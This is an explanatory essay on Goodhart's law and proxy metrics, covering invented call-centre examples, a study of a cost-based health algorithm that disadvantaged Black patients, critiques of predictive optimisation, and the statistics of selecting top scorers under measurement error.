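# When optimising a single metric fails and when it works

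## Goals, metrics and optimisation

Most large organisations use metrics to guide their decisions, and automated systems have little else to guide them. A school that wants educated pupils tracks exam results, and a video site that wants satisfied viewers tracks minutes watched. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure tends to lose its value as a measure once it becomes a target. Economists, education researchers and people who train AI systems all cite it, usually to warn that optimising a metric will ruin the goal it stands for. This sometimes happens, but in other cases the metric and the goal improve together.

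### From a goal to a decision

In an invented example, a broadband company buys software to manage its call centre. The company's *goal* is for customers with a broken connection to get it working again. A goal is what the people running a system want to achieve, whether or not anyone can measure it. Software can't act on this goal as stated, so somebody first has to write a problem statement narrow enough to work on, such as "help more customers per hour of paid staff time", and then choose a *metric*, a number that the system computes and tries to raise or lower. The company chooses calls per agent per hour because the phone system already logs when each call starts and ends.

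The next component is the optimiser, meaning whatever searches for choices that score well. Here it is a program that tries out scripts, routing rules and time limits and keeps the ones that produce the most calls per hour. Its decisions include sending a caller to a particular agent, having the agent read script 14, and flashing a warning at the five-minute mark. These decisions affect whether a caller gets a faulty router replaced or is told to switch it off and on again and has to ring back the next day.

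Calls per hour is a *proxy metric*, a metric that stands in for a goal that is hard, slow or impossible to measure. Whether a connection stayed fixed is something the company would learn weeks later, if at all. Suppose it did eventually run a careful survey, and found this (the figures are as invented as the company):

| Calls per agent per hour | Share of calls that fix the problem | Problems fixed per hour |
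|---|---|---|
| 6 | 90% | 5.4 |
| 8 | 80% | 6.4 |
| 10 | 64% | 6.4 |
| 12 | 45% | 5.4 |
| 15 | 20% | 3.0 |

Raising the rate from 6 calls an hour to 8 helps customers, but raising it from 8 to 10 makes no difference to them. Going past 10 is *over-optimisation*, the stage at which raising the metric further reduces how well the goal is met. At 12 calls an hour, the score is double what it was at 6, but customers are only as well off as they were at 6. Unfixed faults also lead to repeat calls, which raise the score when they are short.

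How far down the table the company ends up depends on *optimisation pressure*, which is how strongly the system selects choices for their score. A manager who tries ten scripts and keeps the best one applies a little. Using a program to try 1,000 and keep the best applies much more, even if the metric and the manager's good intentions are the same. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) formalise this in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*. Write *s* for a possible state of the system, *G(s)* for its value by the goal and *M(s)* for its score. The "regulator", their term for whoever is in charge, can't act on *G* directly, so they pick a cutoff *c* and allow only the states where *M(s)* ≥ *c*. Raising *c* raises the pressure. Keeping the best of ten scripts is roughly like setting *c* at the top tenth of scores, and keeping the best of 1,000 is roughly like setting it at the top thousandth.

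People can optimise a metric too. In *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution*, competition between people plays the same role as optimisation pressure in an AI system. If the call centre's staff compete for a bonus tied to calls per hour, they will look for ways to raise that number, including some that the software would not find.

### Why anyone uses a number

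An AI system needs a single number to maximise, so its designers have to write an objective function, a piece of code that reduces complicated inputs to that number. The system then picks the options that make the number largest.

Human organisations have more choice, but they still use metrics, partly because of their size. The writer Dan Davies argues in *goodhart as epistemologist* that unless a manager can hold the whole system in their head, somebody has to take measurements and write reports, and that going by the "vibe" becomes less workable as the system grows. On accountability, Davies asks how a university can claim to care what kinds of people it admits if it never measures this. Manheim (2023) suggests in *Building less-flawed metrics* that a year-end bonus may motivate people less than immediate feedback, and credits metrics with real improvements in business, medicine and education.

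The American psychologist Donald Campbell wanted government to be more consistent. In *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976), later reprinted in a journal as Campbell (2011), he recommended that oversubscribed social programmes admit people strictly by a score for need or merit. He thought the gain in fairness would outweigh the cost. He noted that administrators resisted because they liked being free to make exceptions, even to rules they had written themselves.

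People also choose metrics for convenience, which is harder to defend. Manheim warns that data that is easy to collect is rarely the data that matters. The invented company chose calls per hour because the phone logs already existed. There are similar cases in real systems. An American health-care algorithm used patients' costs in place of their medical needs, and social media feeds rank posts by clicks because clicks arrive within seconds.

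### Campbell's two laws

Campbell was enthusiastic about numerical rules, but he also wrote one of the most famous warnings about them. His 1976 paper contains what he called "pessimistic laws". The more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more it will tend to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". He presented a version of the paper at a conference in Visegrád, Hungary, in May 1974, a year before Goodhart's remark, and Manheim thinks Campbell probably had the idea first.

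Pressure to improve an indicator can damage both the indicator and the process it measures, as can happen with police clearance rates (the share of crimes that a department solves). Drawing on Jerome Skolnick's work, Campbell described departments that, under pressure over a low rate, made the figure misleading by not recording complaints or by recording them only after solving the crime. Justice also suffered, because a burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to more of the department's unsolved burglaries, including, Skolnick believed, many he hadn't committed.

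Campbell also describes an employment office similar to the invented call centre. When the office judged its staff by how many cases they handled, they rushed through interviews that did little good. Judging them by how many people they placed in jobs didn't solve the problem, because staff then concentrated on the applicants who were easiest to place and neglected those who most needed help.

Campbell rightly called this evidence "predominantly anecdotal", since these cases came to notice because they went wrong. His closest approach to a comparison was Chicago, where the vote count had elaborate safeguards and the census had few, yet people trusted the census and suspected the votes. His explanation was that votes had always decided who got jobs, money and power, while census figures had until recently decided very little. But he also listed the American cost-of-living index among the indicators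 that seemed "relatively immune to distortion", even though he said it was regularly used in political decisions. He wanted researchers to find out why.

### What Goodhart claimed

Goodhart was dealing with a narrower problem. In the early 1970s central banks wanted to control inflation but couldn't do so directly, so they began to set targets for the money supply, which they hoped to manage and which had moved together with inflation in the past. *Goodhart's law* (2018) recalls that each country tended to choose the monetary aggregate (a particular way of adding up cash and deposits) that had so far shown the most stable relationship with national income in money terms, and hence with inflation. By 1975 many of those relationships had broken down. The oil shock and a property bust would account for some of that, but Goodhart noticed that the breakdown seemed most extreme for the aggregates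 the central banks had chosen. Governor Bouey of the Bank of Canada supposedly said, "We did not leave the monetary targets; rather they left us." Chosen aggregates could be expected to do somewhat worse than before, since the one with the best past record probably owes part of it to luck, but luck running out would only bring it back towards the others.

At a 1975 conference in Sydney, Goodhart summed up the experience by saying that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". He meant this as "a humorous, throwaway line", based on some limited observation and no deeper analysis.

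McIntyre (2000) repeats the standard explanation, which is still plausible. Financial institutions can easily invent new types of asset, so if the authorities restrict one kind of deposit, banks can offer another that the target doesn't count. Steele's *What is Goodhart's Law?* (1999) illustrates the general point with wedding rings. Suppose ring sales reliably predict births a year or so later, and a government that wants fewer births restricts the sale of rings. Couples will marry without rings, or have children without marrying, and the births will continue. The correlation was real, but it depended on customs and rules that held while statisticians were collecting the data, and the new policy changed them. The economist Robert Lucas made a closely related argument with more theory behind it. Steele notes that it also offers a solution, because a forecast can survive a change of policy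 if it already allows for how people will react.

The best-known wording of Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ...", came later, from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. It appears in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), her article about the audit of British universities, and follows a similar phrase that Keith Hoskin had published the year before. Strathern was writing about examination performance, where an upper second-class degree became a poorer guide to which students were better as more of them came to expect one.

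Strathern's version is much broader than Goodhart's. Goodhart described a correlation between something the authorities could influence and something else they cared about. Strathern's sentence leaves out the second thing and applies to any measure. Davies objects that this can't be right, because a thermostat both measures and targets a room's temperature, and the temperature remains a good measure of what the thermostat controls. A vaccination campaign that aims to reduce smallpox cases can likewise keep using the number of cases as a measure. Goodhart was not against targets either. Davies adds in *trying to do something you probably shouldn't* that Goodhart was an international adviser on New Zealand's Reserve Bank Act of 1989, which began modern inflation targeting, where a central bank aims at inflation itself.

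Davies concludes that people should target the thing they care about, but the claim that nobody can game a measure of real output is too strong. One reader commented on the post that smallpox counts include only detected or reported cases, so an official could lower the count by testing less or by frightening the people who report. Davies would call this a problem of accurate measurement rather than an instance of Goodhart's law. That is a fair point about terminology, but the vaccination campaign would still have an unreliable count. Still, the thermostat differs from the money supply, because warming the thermometer is nearly the same as warming the room, whereas holding down one type of bank deposit was never that close to holding down prices.

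### Four ways for the link to break

Manheim and Garrabrant use "Goodhart effect" for any case in which optimisation makes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy collapse. They acknowledge that this doesn't match what Goodhart originally discussed. Their classification has four variants:

- *Regressional.* A score is part goal and part noise, so selecting for high scores also selects for noise. The example in *Embedded Agency* (2019) is a basketball team that drafts players on height alone.
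- *Extremal.* Hard selection pushes the system into a range where the old relationship no longer holds. Calls per hour might go along with good service between 6 and 8 and tell you nothing of the kind at 15.
- *Causal.* The people in charge intervene in a way that moves the metric without moving the goal, or that changes how the two are connected. A teacher who alters the marks raises the scores and teaches nobody anything, and Steele's ban on wedding rings is a mistake of the same family.
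- *Adversarial.* Other people, with goals of their own, respond to the metric. In a story that may not be true, British officials in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras, and some people bred cobras to collect it.

Only the regressional kind is unavoidable, because every inexact metric contains some error. It is also the mildest. In Manheim and Garrabrant's simple model, high scorers are better than average when measured against the goal, but not as good as their scores suggest. Regressional and extremal effects can both arise from selection alone. Causal effects require an intervention by whoever is in charge, and adversarial effects require someone else with a reason to act, though real cases often involve more than one kind.

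### When the saying holds

Goodhart said "will tend to", which allows for exceptions that the popular version leaves out. The popular version also conflates a measure becoming less useful with a failure to achieve the goal. If every student works harder to reach an upper second, the grade distinguishes between them less well than before, even though they may all have learned more.

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) distinguishes these outcomes by what happens to the goal as the cutoff on the metric rises without limit. With *no* Goodhart effect, the metric stays informative and the goal climbs to its maximum. In the *benign* case, the correlation between the two fades among the top scorers, but the goal still climbs to its maximum. In the *weak* case, the goal levels off below its maximum. In the *strong* case, it falls to its minimum, as it would in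 the invented call centre if calls got so short that agents fixed nothing.

In their model, the outcome depends on how the gap between metric and goal is distributed and how that gap varies with the goal. They acknowledge that nobody in a real setting can observe the goal or the gap directly. The company with the call centre has its phone logs and perhaps a survey. So the question is when pushing hard on a metric keeps improving the goal, when it stops helping and when it does harm, and what someone could check beforehand to tell which to expect.

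## Turning a goal into something a system can predict

The invented broadband company went wrong when it chose calls per hour as its metric, before its software had tried a single script. Similarly, somebody building a predictive system has to choose which recorded quantity it will learn to predict. That choice can affect who gets help more than anything the engineers do afterwards. A badly chosen target doesn't fit neatly into Manheim and Garrabrant's four variants, which describe a link between metric and goal that breaks down under optimisation. The target can be wrong from the first day, even if nobody games it or optimises hard for it.

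### From a vague aim to a threshold

A hospital group might want to take better care of its sickest patients. Nobody can compute that goal, so the group looks for a decision that a computer could inform, such as which patients should get the limited places in a programme with dedicated nurses. To rank the patients, it needs a *target variable*, or *label*, which is the recorded quantity that engineers train a system to predict. It then sets a threshold, the score above which a patient gets a place.

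Most of the problems arise in choosing the label. The system learns from past cases, so the label must already be recorded for thousands of people. Databases contain diagnoses, test results and bills, but not how much care a person needs, so somebody has to use one of these records as the label or combine several.

The way people phrase the decision matters too. *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (Passi and Barocas, 2019) describes how American universities use "financial-aid leveraging". A university with $20,000 to give away could cover the full tuition of one student who can't afford to come, or split the money into four discounts for richer applicants who would otherwise go elsewhere and who will pay the rest of their fees if they enrol. A university that uses software to predict how large a discount would win each applicant will tend to split the money. The predictions may be excellent,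 and a critic of the policy would object only to the university's choice of what to predict.

### A health programme that ranked patients by cost

A well-documented case of a badly chosen label comes from American health care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial product that health systems used to choose patients for "high-risk care management". These programmes give people with complicated illnesses a team of nurses and extra primary care appointments, and places are scarce because the programmes are expensive. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers apply tools of this kind to about 200 million people in the United States each year.

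The team had the commercial algorithm's inputs, objective and scores, which outside researchers rarely get to see, along with the patients' later medical records. The data came from one large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015, and the main sample contained 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 White patients, all of them insured. The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, including diagnoses, procedures, medications and costs but not race, to predict each patient's total medical spending in the following year. Patients above the 97th percentile of the score qualified automatically for the programme. Primary care doctors received information about patients above the 55th percentile and were asked to consider enrolling them.

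The score predicted spending about equally well for both groups, so it would have passed a check of whether a given score meant the same spending for both races. At the median score, Black patients later cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059.

Among patients with scores at the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. A count of conditions is a crude measure, but laboratory results and vital signs also showed that Black patients were sicker at the same score, with higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes, worse kidney function and more anaemia. The researchers then simulated a fairer ranking by replacing healthier White patients above the programme's threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the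 Black share of the group that qualified automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The gap arose because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients' care cost $1,801 less per year on average. They had less inpatient surgery and specialist care, but more emergency visits and dialysis. The study couldn't establish why, though it lists plausible reasons, including transport, time off work, mistrust of the health system and the way doctors treat Black patients. Medical bills reflect both how ill people are and how easily they get care, so a model that predicts bills accurately has to reproduce the lower spending on Black patients. A more powerful model would have reproduced it more closely.

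Choosing cost was reasonable, because sicker patients cost more on average and the programme existed partly to save money. When the Society of Actuaries evaluated ten widely used algorithms of this type, it also judged them by how well they predicted cost.

### Three labels, one set of patients

Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models to find out how much depended on the label. They trained them in the same way on the same patients, again without using race. One model predicted total cost, one predicted avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and one predicted the number of chronic conditions that would flare up during the year. Each model was trained on a random two-thirds of the data and tested on the rest. The table shows the share of each outcome accounted for by the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

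| Label used in training | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black share of the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The researchers call the models' performance "notably similar", since no outcome varies by more than 4.4 percentage points between them. This is slightly generous, because 14.8% of chronic conditions is about two-fifths more than 10.5%. A hospital that cared about chronic illness would want to know this, but would see it only if it calculated that column. The Black share of the highest-risk group varies by 12.6 points and nearly doubles from the top row to the bottom. Each model does best on the label it learned from, so a hospital that compared the three on cost alone would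 pick the cost model and think it had chosen well.

Doctors made many of the enrolment decisions, but their discretion corrected very little of the problem. Among the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Enrolling people at random within each band of scores would have made the figure 18.3%, which was not a statistically significant difference (P = 0.83). Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health within each band would have raised it to 26.9%. Enrolling the same number of people by predicted health alone, ignoring the cost score, would have raised it to 29.2%. This last method would also have reached patients with 7.6% of all active chronic conditions, against 3.3% for those who enrolled. The comparison is a little unfair to the doctors, because the simulations leave out administrative rules that also affected who could join.

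The researchers then contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 of its own patients. It found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Together, the researchers and the manufacturer kept the inputs and training process but replaced the label with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost. Changing the label alone reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758 conditions. However, this reduction was measured in patient records, using a measure closely related to the health measure in the new label, and nobody had yet shown that the change made patients healthier.

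### Why accuracy can't reveal a wrong label

Engineers normally check a model by holding back some of the data and comparing the model's predictions with what happened. If the held-back data records cost, the check measures how well the model predicts cost, but it can't detect that cost was the wrong thing to predict, because the test data uses the same substitute as the training data. Passi and Barocas make this point about arrests, which developers of criminal-justice software use in place of crimes. Suppose police patrol one district heavily and make more arrests there for the same behaviour. A model that predicts high risk for the district's residents will score well when more of them get arrested.

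Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2021), in *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B*, argue that mismeasured labels can reproduce racial bias on a large scale, and that this mechanism is harder to detect than others. The comparison is reasonable, because a model trained on too few patients from some group will show larger errors when tested on that group, while a test that uses the wrong label will show nothing unusual. The researchers in the hospital study found the problem only because they could link the scores to a different kind of record, such as blood tests.

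A faulty label also undermines the standard advice to give a model all the available information and let it ignore whatever doesn't help. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) shows that an extra input can improve predictions of the label while making predictions of the true outcome worse. Suppose two people have the same number of past arrests, but one lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. That person has probably offended less, because it takes fewer offences there to build up the same arrest record. If neighbourhood has little effect on behaviour itself, that person is also less likely to offend in future, but more likely to be arrested again because the police are still nearby. A model that predicts arrests and uses neighbourhood as an input will therefore raise this person's score when it should lower it.

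The mathematics is short. Compare a simple model that uses inputs *X* with a complex one that also uses *Z*, and suppose each gives the best possible estimate of the label from its inputs. Adding *Z* changes the average squared error on the *true* outcome by

*V* − 2*C*

Here *V* is the variance of the adjustments that *Z* makes to the predictions among people with the same *X*. *C* is the covariance between those adjustments and the true outcome among the same people. Both are averaged over *X*. Because *V* can't be negative, any adjustment makes the predictions worse if *C* is zero or negative, meaning that the adjustments are useless or tend to move predictions in the wrong direction. If the label differs from the true outcome only by independent noise, the usual advice generally holds.

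But *C* depends on the true outcome, which nobody has recorded. In a test on 25,918 felony arrest cases from a large American county, the researchers had real data on later arrests but had to simulate later crimes. Leaving out neighbourhood gave better predictions of crime when they assumed that, among people of the same age and arrest record, those arrested in heavily policed areas were less likely to reoffend, while including it was better when they assumed those people were sufficiently more likely to reoffend. Arrest data can't show which assumption is right.

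Zanger-Tishler and colleagues ran a better check on health data, using synthetic records that the hospital study had released and that were built to resemble the real ones. They trained two models to predict cost. One used 150 inputs, including past spending and demographics, and the other used only the 128 that described the patient's current health. For each model, they counted how many of the patients it would have enrolled had at least three chronic diseases the following year. The smaller model enrolled more of these patients at every programme size, and it also enrolled more Black patients. An organisation that has no better label than cost can apparently still reduce the damage by leaving out inputs that relate more to spending than to illness.

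### People at risk and people who would benefit

Even a perfect measure of need would leave a gap between prediction and decision. Suppose a care programme has one place left and two candidates, with these invented chances of going into hospital during the year:

| | Without the programme | With the programme | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient A | 60% | 58% | 2 points |
| Patient B | 30% | 15% | 15 points |

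Ranking by risk gives the place to patient A, who may have an illness that extra appointments can't do much about. Giving it to patient B would prevent more than seven times as many admissions on average. But each patient either joined the programme or didn't, so the records contain only one of the two outcomes for each person. Estimating the last column takes an experiment or strong assumptions about who joined and why.

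Obermeyer and colleagues acknowledge that health systems get round this by assuming that the people with the greatest needs will benefit most. Their new label measures need better but still relies on that assumption. They suggest that avoidable cost might be a useful label, because these programmes seem to work mainly by preventing the sudden deteriorations that put people in hospital. This label is closer to what the programme can change, though it still predicts who will have the problem.

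*Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) gives another example of this gap, a student who is very likely to drop out because they are moving to another city. The prediction is correct, but extra tutoring would not keep the student enrolled. The paper also cites a hospital readmission model that rated patients with asthma as low risk. Those patients did well because doctors tended to send them to intensive care. A hospital that used the scores to decide who could do without intensive care would remove the treatment that had made the scores low.

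Some decisions may need only a prediction. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, who defend this use of machine learning, compare such decisions to taking an umbrella. The umbrella has no effect on the rain, so a forecast is all you need. Wang and colleagues reply that they have not come across a policy problem in which someone could find the best intervention without a model of cause and effect. That may well be true, but finding the best intervention is a demanding standard. If a hospital currently allocates places badly, ranking by need could be a large improvement, even if ranking by benefit would be a larger one. Only a trial could show how large the difference is.

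### How people choose a target in practice

*Problem Formulation and Fairness* describes a much less orderly way of choosing a target than textbooks do, which tend to treat the choice as something to settle before the technical work. One of the paper's two researchers saw this process while working as a data scientist at a large American technology company for six months in 2017.

The project belonged to a subsidiary they call CarCorp, which sold car dealers the details of people who wanted a loan but had poor credit. A manager wanted to improve the "quality" of these leads so that dealers would keep buying them. Staff disagreed about what quality meant. Some thought it depended on the person's salary, others on whether the dealer had the right car in stock. They settled on whether the dealer could finance the person. Dealers had different rules, so this meant predicting each dealer's decisions,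 but few dealers shared that information with the company.

The team fell back on credit scores, which it had for only about a tenth of its leads, and only as ranges that varied between suppliers. Business experience suggested that a score above 500 greatly improved a person's chances, so the team defined a good lead as a person with a score above 500. But many people were in the range from 476 to 525, and the data scientist's models could sort them only slightly better than a coin flip. Free tax data didn't help. The team would have had to buy commercial credit data to find out whether it helped, and decided not to. Two months later the company halted the project.

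Each substitution was defensible, and each would have changed who was offered a loan. Matching people to dealers by the dealers' past decisions would have given most people some chance, but also repeated any prejudices the dealers had. A cutoff at 500 would have hidden everyone below it, including people like those dealers had financed before, though it might have introduced dealers to customers they normally overlooked. Passi and Barocas found that the staff never explicitly debated these consequences. They discussed which data they had, what it cost and whether the model worked.

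This is one project at one company, but interviews with other data scientists suggest it isn't unusual. *Measurement as Bricolage* (Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with fifteen of them, eight in education and seven in health care. "Bricolage" means making do with whatever is at hand. The interviewees wanted a target to be valid, meaning that it captured the thing they cared about, but also predictable, simple, cheap to collect and usable elsewhere. When these aims conflicted, they often compromised on validity. Several had firm minimums for predictive performance, but none had an equivalent minimum for validity. One dropped any project that scored below 0.7 on a common scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect.

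A researcher studying complications of diabetes first tried to predict heart disease, found it hard, and switched to kidney disease because the available test results were closely related to it. The relationship was so close that it was unclear whether the model had found anything new or whether its predictions partly restated the definition of the outcome. The researcher accepted this because the project was meant to demonstrate a method, but would have been more worried if the model were going to be used on patients.

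Making do can still produce a good target. A data scientist at an online maths platform wanted to know whether changes to its lessons helped weak readers, but only a small fraction of schools had supplied reading scores. The data scientist built a model that estimated reading ability from pupils' work on an early lesson, then checked it against the real scores from those schools. Guerdan and colleagues call this "bridging", and it supplies the outside check that the hospital's cost score lacked. Another team was building a model to flag coeliac disease. It predicted test results accurately, but the team abandoned it after realising that doctors had ordered tests only for patients who already looked ill. The model was supposed to screen everyone who came to the clinic, and no accuracy figure would have revealed this mismatch.

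Until recently, slow model-building limited how many targets a team could try. Guo, Gotz and Wang (2026), in *Risks and Opportunities in Human-Machine Teaming in Operationalizing Machine Learning Target Variables*, studied what people do when they can test a new target almost instantly. They gave 48 participants survey data from students during the COVID-19 pandemic and asked them to choose a target that would identify students whose studies or mental health had suffered. Participants could use any of ten yes-or-no survey answers, or join two of them with "or", which gave 55 candidates. For each candidate, the software trained a model and reported its sensitivity, the share of positive cases it caught.

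Each participant used two of four versions of the software. One version gave no recommendations. The others ranked the candidates by sensitivity, by relevance to the goal, or by a combination of both. A language model estimated relevance from similarity in meaning. People who got no recommendations tended to begin with relevant targets and drift towards ones that were easier to predict. They and those who saw the sensitivity ranking ended up with less relevant targets than people who could see a relevance score. They didn't seem to notice, since participants described their final choice as moderately relevant whichever version they used.

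The participants were students with some training in machine learning, and experts in a field might stick more firmly to what they know about it. The study is also somewhat circular, because it steered people with a relevance score and then judged their choices by that score, although the pattern held when Guo and colleagues used the participants' own judgements of relevance. Anyone who keeps the most predictable of 55 targets is optimising the question itself for predictability.

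### Better labels or fewer predictions

Critics draw different conclusions from this. Wang and colleagues think the problem lies with a whole class of systems, which they call "predictive optimization". An organisation using such a system predicts something about a person's future with machine learning, then makes a decision about that person based on the prediction. The definition excludes hand-written eligibility rules and models that imitate past human judgements. They gathered 47 possible examples from 387 reports, articles and web pages, and picked eight with serious consequences, in areas such as bail, child protection, hiring, credit and medical risk.

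"Against Predictive Optimization" makes seven objections. A good prediction may not lead to a good decision, and the target is rarely the thing people care about. Training data often comes from a different population from the one the system will judge. Many social outcomes are hard to predict at all. Errors can fall more heavily on some groups in ways that no adjustment to the algorithm will remove. People often can't contest a decision effectively, and they may change their behaviour to get a better score. The evidence on predictability includes COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. It had access to 137 facts about each defendant, but a simple model with two facts did nearly as well.

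They argue that developers justify these systems by promising accuracy, fairness and efficiency, and that the objections undermine all three promises. They don't reject every such system, and they see little harm in predicting who might want a travel advert. But they want to reverse the burden of proof, so that developers have to justify a system before anyone uses it, instead of outsiders having to show that it does harm. They supply 27 questions for developers to answer first. For scarce goods such as university places, they suggest considering a lottery among everyone who meets a minimum standard, which would at least mean admitting that nobody can predict how those people will compare.

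The shift in the burden of proof is the most persuasive part, because the developer usually holds the data that would expose a bad label. The evidence for a general presumption against these systems is weaker. The researchers found some support for all seven objections in all eight cases, but much of it was partial or circumstantial, including all of the support in the case of a life-insurance score. They reasonably blame companies' secrecy, but that doesn't make the evidence stronger. Finding a problem in every case also gives little indication of how large it is, or whether the rules and human judgements that the system replaced were any better.

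Obermeyer and colleagues draw the opposite lesson from their own case. They write that "label biases are fixable" and that developers need to change the data they feed the algorithm, not the statistical method. The 84% reduction is good evidence that a better label can repair much of a serious fault. It addresses only the objection about targets, and the system still relies on the assumption that the sickest patients benefit most. But the repair may be enough to make a system worth using when the alternative is the old score or no help in choosing patients.

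Whether the repair can work elsewhere depends on what has been measured. The hospital already had diagnoses and blood tests, so its records contained a better label. Courts have no record of unreported crimes, so predicting convictions instead of arrests would still leave them out. For cases in between, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest collecting the true outcome for a small group of people and using it to compare candidate labels, even if the group is too small to train a model. For the care programme, this could have meant examining a few hundred patients on either side of the 97th percentile, which would have cost far more than using their billing data.

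## Choosing the highest scorers when the metric contains error

Even a well-chosen target contains error. Suppose the invented broadband company replaces calls per hour with the share of faults each script fixes in a short trial. This is close to what the company wants, but some scripts will happen to get easy callers. If the company tries 1,000 scripts and keeps the top scorer, it will probably get a good script that also had a lucky trial. How much the luck matters depends on how often very large errors occur. In some cases, they cancel the whole benefit of choosing the top scorer.

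The usual model is *M* = *G* + ξ, where *G* is how good a script really is, *M* is its score, and ξ (the Greek letter xi) is the error. In the simplest version, the error is independent of *G*, so good and bad scripts are equally likely to have a lucky trial. This is Manheim and Garrabrant's regressional variant of Goodhart's law.

### Normal errors

Measure everything from the average, so that an average script has *G* = 0 and *M* = 0. If the goal and the error both follow normal distributions, the expected goal of a script with score *m* is

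*m* × Cov(*G*, *M*) / Var(*M*)

Because the error is independent of the goal, Cov(*G*, *M*) equals Var(*G*). The fraction is then the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between scripts. This share equals ρ², where ρ is the correlation between metric and goal. The standard deviation of the scores is 1/ρ times that of the goal, so when each is measured in its own standard deviations, one factor of ρ cancels. A score *z* standard deviations above average therefore predicts a goal ρ*z* standard deviations above average.

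The highest-scoring of 1,000 scripts is about 3.24 standard deviations above average on the metric. If the metric and the goal have a correlation of 0.9, that script's expected goal value is 0.9 × 3.24, or about 2.9 standard deviations above average. The table gives the same calculation for other numbers of scripts and for a much worse metric.

| Scripts tried | Expected score of the best | Its expected goal, ρ = 0.9 | Its expected goal, ρ = 0.5 |
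|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.38 | 0.77 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 2.26 | 1.25 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.92 | 1.62 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 4.38 | 2.43 |

The top scorer's result on the goal is, on average, lower than its score, which statisticians call regression to the mean, but it keeps rising as the number of options grows. The top scorer among a million scripts on the poor metric is better, on average, than the top scorer among 100 on the good one. The gains slow down because the top score grows roughly in proportion to √(2 ln *N*) for *N* options.

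*Photons = Tokens* (2026) applies the same model to AI benchmarks and calls the part of the gain that comes from error "pure gaming", which is misleading because nobody in the model is gaming anything. As the paper warns, this part grows without bound as selection gets harder, but the real improvement grows in proportion to it. At ρ = 0.9, 81% of every gain in the raw score is real, however hard the company selects.

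### The optimiser's curse

The company will still be disappointed if it reads the winning script's score as an estimate of the goal, because it will expect 3.6 (in standard deviations of the goal) and get 2.9. The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimiser's curse in 2006. In their example, which the reference article *Optimizer's curse* quotes, someone estimates the value of three options that are all worth zero. Each estimate is right on average, with a standard deviation of one. Picking the option with the highest estimate overstates its value by 0.85 on average. Smith and Winkler's *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) replaced the figures from another simulation but kept its main finding, that the disappointment shrinks as the options' true values move further apart.

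In *The optimizer's curse* (2026), the statistician Andrew Gelman writes that a person choosing between options overestimates what they will gain, because they have selected the ones that look good. He stresses that their decisions aren't bad. He agrees with a reader that the "winner's curse" in auctions has a similar structure. If several builders bid for a contract and all misjudge the cost somewhat, the lowest bidder has probably underestimated it and may lose money.

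Shrinking each estimate towards the average, by more when the estimate is less reliable, corrects the over-optimism. This changes the forecasts but not the ranking if every option is equally reliable. If reliability varies, the ranking can change too. Suppose the company gave script A a long trial, with an error half as spread out as the real differences between scripts, and gave script B a short trial, with an error twice as spread out. Script A scores 2 and script B scores 3. Shrinking gives 2 × 1/(1 + 0.25) = 1.6 for A and 3 × 1/(1 + 4) = 0.6 for B, so the company should choose A. A 2012 paper by Denrell and Liu, cited in a discussion of *The optimizer's curse and wrong-way reductions*, found that the top performers may not be the best ones when extreme results are a sign of unreliability. In that situation, choosing the top scorer without correcting for unreliability is a bad decision.

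### Errors with heavier tails

All of this relied on normal errors, which become rare very quickly as they get larger, but other kinds of error become rare more slowly. If the company keeps any script that scores above a cutoff of, for example, 10, a script worth 1 needs an error of more than 9 to pass, and a script worth 0 needs an error of more than 10. The table shows how many times more likely the better script is to pass. The normal errors have a standard deviation of 1, the exponential errors have an average of 1, and the power-law errors exceed a size *x* with a probability proportional to *x*<sup>−2.5</sup>.

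| Cutoff | Normal error | Exponential error | Power-law error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.0 | 2.7 | 5.7 |
| 5 | 110 | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 14,800 | 2.7 | 1.3 |

With normal errors, a one-point advantage becomes decisive as the cutoff rises. With exponential errors, it helps equally at every cutoff, so raising the cutoff means fewer scripts pass but the mix of good and bad stays the same. With power-law errors, the advantage eventually makes almost no difference, because an error of 9 is nearly as rare as an error of 10. The scripts that pass are then the ones with extremely large errors.

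El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, calculated how choosing the highest scorers affects the goal. In their easiest case, the goal is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, and the error is exponentially distributed. As selection becomes stricter, the expected value of the goal rises, then levels off. By their formula, it levels off at about 0.90 if the average error is a tenth of the goal's range and at about 0.58 if the average error equals the range, compared with 0.5 for choosing at random.

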